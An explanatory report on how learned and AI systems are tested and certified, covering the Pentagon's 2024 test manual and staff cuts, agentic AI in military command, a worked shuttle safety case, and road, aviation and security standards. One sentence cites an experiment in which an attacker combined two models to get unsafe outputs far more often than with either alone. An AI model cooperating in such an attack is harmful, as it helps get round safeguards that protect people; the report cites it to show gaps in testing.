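The manual describes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to adjust the training. They share the third with the testers, which makes it an ordinary held-out test. Testers keep the fourth hidden from the developers. This set must represent real operating conditions, include examples unlike the training data and allow for faulty inputs. It should also grow over time.

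The withheld set therefore combines a representative sample with a stress test. Testers need to score the two parts separately, because a combined score would neither estimate the failure rate in use nor clearly measure any one weakness.

Under the manual, testers must also consider that training twice on the same data can produce different models, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their 50 networks. Testers examine whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it can handle. After the system enters service, they look for changes in the incoming data and support a way to return to an earlier version.

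*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) points out that many research methods for testing AI don't suit this arrangement, because the developers and the government's testers belong to separate organisations. To address this, the manual requires programme managers to give testers access to the training data and the model's technical details.

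Each programme sets its own required scores, and a Washington think tank warned that technical scores may not correspond to performance in operations (CNAS, 2025). The manual doesn't apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, but the department intends to add them when test procedures have matured.

### Fewer people to check the evidence

The manual came from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent authority on whether new weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Many of those posts were already empty. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*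 (2025), the office had 94 staff before the order, 12 of them military. By September 2025 it had 45 positions.

The office also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The directorate's head had been a sponsor of the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), a study of how to test AI and other systems that keep changing.

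Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, and he later defended faster buying in general: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is a serious argument, since soldiers who wait years for a weapon are also in danger. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), accepted that the changes had streamlined some processes. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

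The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although some left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. GAO warned of a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. It did not identify any weapon that had done so, and its figures cover all weapons, not just those with AI.

Outsiders also have less information. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a critical letter from two Democratic members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that in February a separate Pentagon office, which oversees the responsible use of military AI, had filled only three of its ten posts. The 2024 manual is clearly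 better than no guidance, but the public cannot tell how well testers are applying it.

### AI agents in command posts

In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined whether known test methods could support such a promise.

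Researchers in one study screened 26 documents, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO, extracted 240 test practices, and interviewed a dozen experts. They worked out what each practice assumes about the system and identified eight assumptions that AI agents weaken. These concern whether testers can specify the system's behaviour, whether it stays stable, whether tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole, and whether a person can supervise the system.

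One of their invented scenarios shows how equivalence classes fail. An agent proposes two transfers. The first moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The second takes away the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignments" might test only the first.

In another scenario, an agent tracks the ships around a naval task group and carries its picture of them over from one watch to the next. That picture mixes sensor observations with the agent's own inferences, which affect its later behaviour. No rule requires a new test because nobody has changed the software, but the old test results gradually stop describing how the system behaves.

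Testing models separately can also mislead. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 per cent of the time with either model alone.

Richard and colleagues ran no tests themselves and chose their interviewees through personal contacts. Secret programmes may already have better methods. The study is good evidence of gaps in published practice, but it doesn't establish that Agent Network is unsafe.

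They recommend replacing the claim that a system is safe in general with narrower claims that evidence can support. For example, testers might claim that an agent is fit for one advisory role under stated conditions, that software blocks certain actions before the agent takes them, and that its results vary between runs by no more than a measured amount. Each piece of evidence would have an expiry condition and a person responsible for it. They leave methods for testing human supervision to later research and call this the largest gap. The gap matters because the armed forces rely heavily on promises of human oversight.

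### What goes into a safety case

Richard and colleagues organise their proposal around claims, evidence and an argument connecting them. A safety case has the same three parts, and the argument is the easiest to neglect.

Suppose a hospital wants a driverless shuttle to carry patients between two buildings, in daylight and dry weather. The developer claims that the shuttle will fail to stop for a person in its path less than once in 100,000 encounters. Proving this by sampling alone would take about 300,000 random encounters without a failure.

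The developer has a smaller sample of 3,000 encounters, which testers draw at random from recordings of the route. The recognition network detects the person in every encounter, so the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people.

The testers then run a stress test with dummies that are bending down or half hidden behind trolleys, and continue until they have 300 cases that the network misses. The shuttle also has a monitor, a separate laser system that brakes for any obstacle. It stops the shuttle in all 300 cases. At 95 per cent confidence, it fails in fewer than 1 per cent of cases like these. Together:

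$$P(\text{no stop}) = P(\text{network misses}) \times P(\text{monitor fails} \mid \text{network misses}) < 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

This is the claimed rate, and both limits hold at the same time with at least 90 per cent confidence. The stress test is essential because the random sample contained no misses to test the monitor on.

A good assessor would ask whether the 300 staged misses resemble the ones that will happen on the route. If the network's real misses mostly involve people stepping out from behind parked vans, the laser may not detect them in time either. If the monitor failed in half of such cases, the limit would rise to 1 in 2,000. The developer would have to show that the route has no parked vans, or stage that situation too.

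The case should also state what would overturn it. A retrained network or a new route would invalidate the evidence from the sample. If the monitor has to brake for people the network missed in clearly more than 1 in 1,000 encounters, the first limit was wrong and the hospital should withdraw the shuttle. The hospital would need a separate claim about unnecessary braking, which can injure passengers.

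### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, which depends on complete specifications, covers hazards caused by faults. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed, because a sensor or an algorithm isn't good enough or because someone misuses the car in a foreseeable way. Under ISO 21448, engineers divide scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. A detector's weakness with umbrellas starts out as an unknown hazard. Once a stress test reveals it, engineers can improve the detector or restrict where the car drives. The standard suits learned systems because it treats the first list of hazards as incomplete, but nobody can count the unknown hazards that remain.

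ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to AI. It covers data selection, training, testing and monitoring after release. Engineers have to connect the results in a safety argument. A PAS is a provisional document that ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 and built around the safety case. Developers must address every topic on its long lists or explain why it doesn't apply, and the standard calls for an independent assessment. It sets no required mileage or pass mark for road tests. The lists should reduce the number of forgotten hazards, although people may be tempted to fill them in mechanically. US federal law does not require carmakers to follow the standard.

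United Nations Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, is more like a traditional test. It covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, and it binds manufacturers in the countries that apply it. In its original form, the automated car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision at that moment is greater than:

$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

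Here $v$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows the car 0.35 seconds to react before it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the difference is 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The car must avoid a vehicle that cuts in 12 metres ahead, provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand. Like the safe-gap formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, this one gives testers exact cases but doesn't cover recognising what has cut in. Manufacturers must also let the authorities audit how they manage safety.

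A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving in general and combine a safety case, an audit, track and road tests, and reporting after release. A UN working party completed the draft in January 2026 for a vote in June. Under the UN's procedure, a regulation adopted in June could not take effect until about January 2027, so Regulation No. 157 is still the one that applies.

### Aircraft

Under the usual standard for aviation software, engineers must be able to trace the code back to written requirements. They can't do this for a network's weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes *learning assurance* instead, which it set out most fully in a 2024 concept paper.

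For a network that finds runways, engineers would first define the distances, angles, weather and lighting in which it must work. They would show that the training and test data cover these conditions completely and in suitable proportions. Next they would test the trained network on separate data, including altered images, and check that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer. In flight, a monitor would detect when conditions fell outside the defined range.

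In effect, engineers trace the data, instead of the code, back to the requirements. This is a sensible substitute, but it depends on the list of conditions being complete. If nobody listed standing water, the data could be complete by EASA's standard and still contain no wet runways.

The concept paper covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team, but not systems that replace them. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for turning this approach into formal specifications.

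### Security certificates

Governments often buy firewalls and similar products only if the products are certified under the Common Criteria, an international security standard. The vendor writes down what the product does, and an accredited laboratory checks it. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes this process, drawing on public documents and experience in one laboratory between 2019 and 2021. If a vendor claims that a product supports twelve encryption methods, the evaluator tries them one at a time and may find that it supports only nine.

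This procedure needs a list, which a learned component does not supply. A vendor could list the types of malicious traffic that a network should detect, but the network's behaviour towards new traffic is a learned function, and people discover its typical failures rather than specifying them in advance. Patel concludes that it is still unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should state or how a laboratory would check it. This conclusion is based on the structure of the standard rather than on evaluations of AI products.

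A certificate also covers only one version in one configuration. Customers already have to choose between installing a security update and keeping the certified version. If a vendor retrained a product's network every week, the certified version would be out of date within a week.

### Fixed tests or safety cases?

The institutions differ in how much developers know about the tests in advance and in who judges the results.

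| | Does the developer know the tests? | Who judges the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense manual | Partly, because testers withhold one set | Military testers |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Mostly, but authorities can vary the cases | A national approval authority |
| Common Criteria | Yes | A laboratory that the vendor pays, under national review |
| UL 4600 | It has no fixed tests | An independent assessor |
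| EASA's approach | It has no fixed tests | The agency |

Supporters of fixed tests argue that they make systems easier to compare and rules easier to enforce. Every manufacturer faces the same test, such as a vehicle cutting in at 12 metres, and an authority that refuses approval can point to a measured failure. With a safety case, each developer chooses its own claims and evidence, so two cases may have little in common.

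The usual objection to a fixed test is that developers can prepare for it. Patel recommends that vendors do so for Common Criteria, because the tests are public and vendors can run them before the laboratory does. This is harmless when the requirement is a list, since a product that supports all twelve encryption methods has met the requirement. But a set of street scenes is only a sample of the situations that matter, so a developer who trains on those scenes can raise the score without making the car better at recognising anything else.

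Withholding the scenes from developers, as the Pentagon does, is a good but incomplete answer to this problem. Each reported result gives developers some information about the hidden set, so testers have to keep replacing its scenes. Developers also can't easily challenge a wrong label in a scene they have never seen.

Safety cases avoid this problem because they have no standard set of scenes that a system could be trained on, and the evidence can fit the particular system. But a safety case can be persuasive and still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the document was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe.

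An assessor who knew little about lasers could make a similar mistake with the hospital shuttle by accepting the 300 staged misses without asking about parked vans. An assessor who depended on the developer for future work might notice the problem and say nothing. Fixed tests also have this conflict of interest, since vendors choose and pay the laboratories under the Common Criteria. But a laboratory that follows a prescribed procedure has less room to be lenient.

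Fixed tests and safety cases work better together, as in the draft UN regulation. Fixed tests can rule out cars that fail at basic tasks, and a safety case can address the hazards of a particular car on particular roads. Combining them still requires skilled and independent assessors, so the cuts at the Pentagon's test office matter more for learned systems than for ordinary ones. When each programme sets its own required scores, someone outside it has to judge whether those scores are right.
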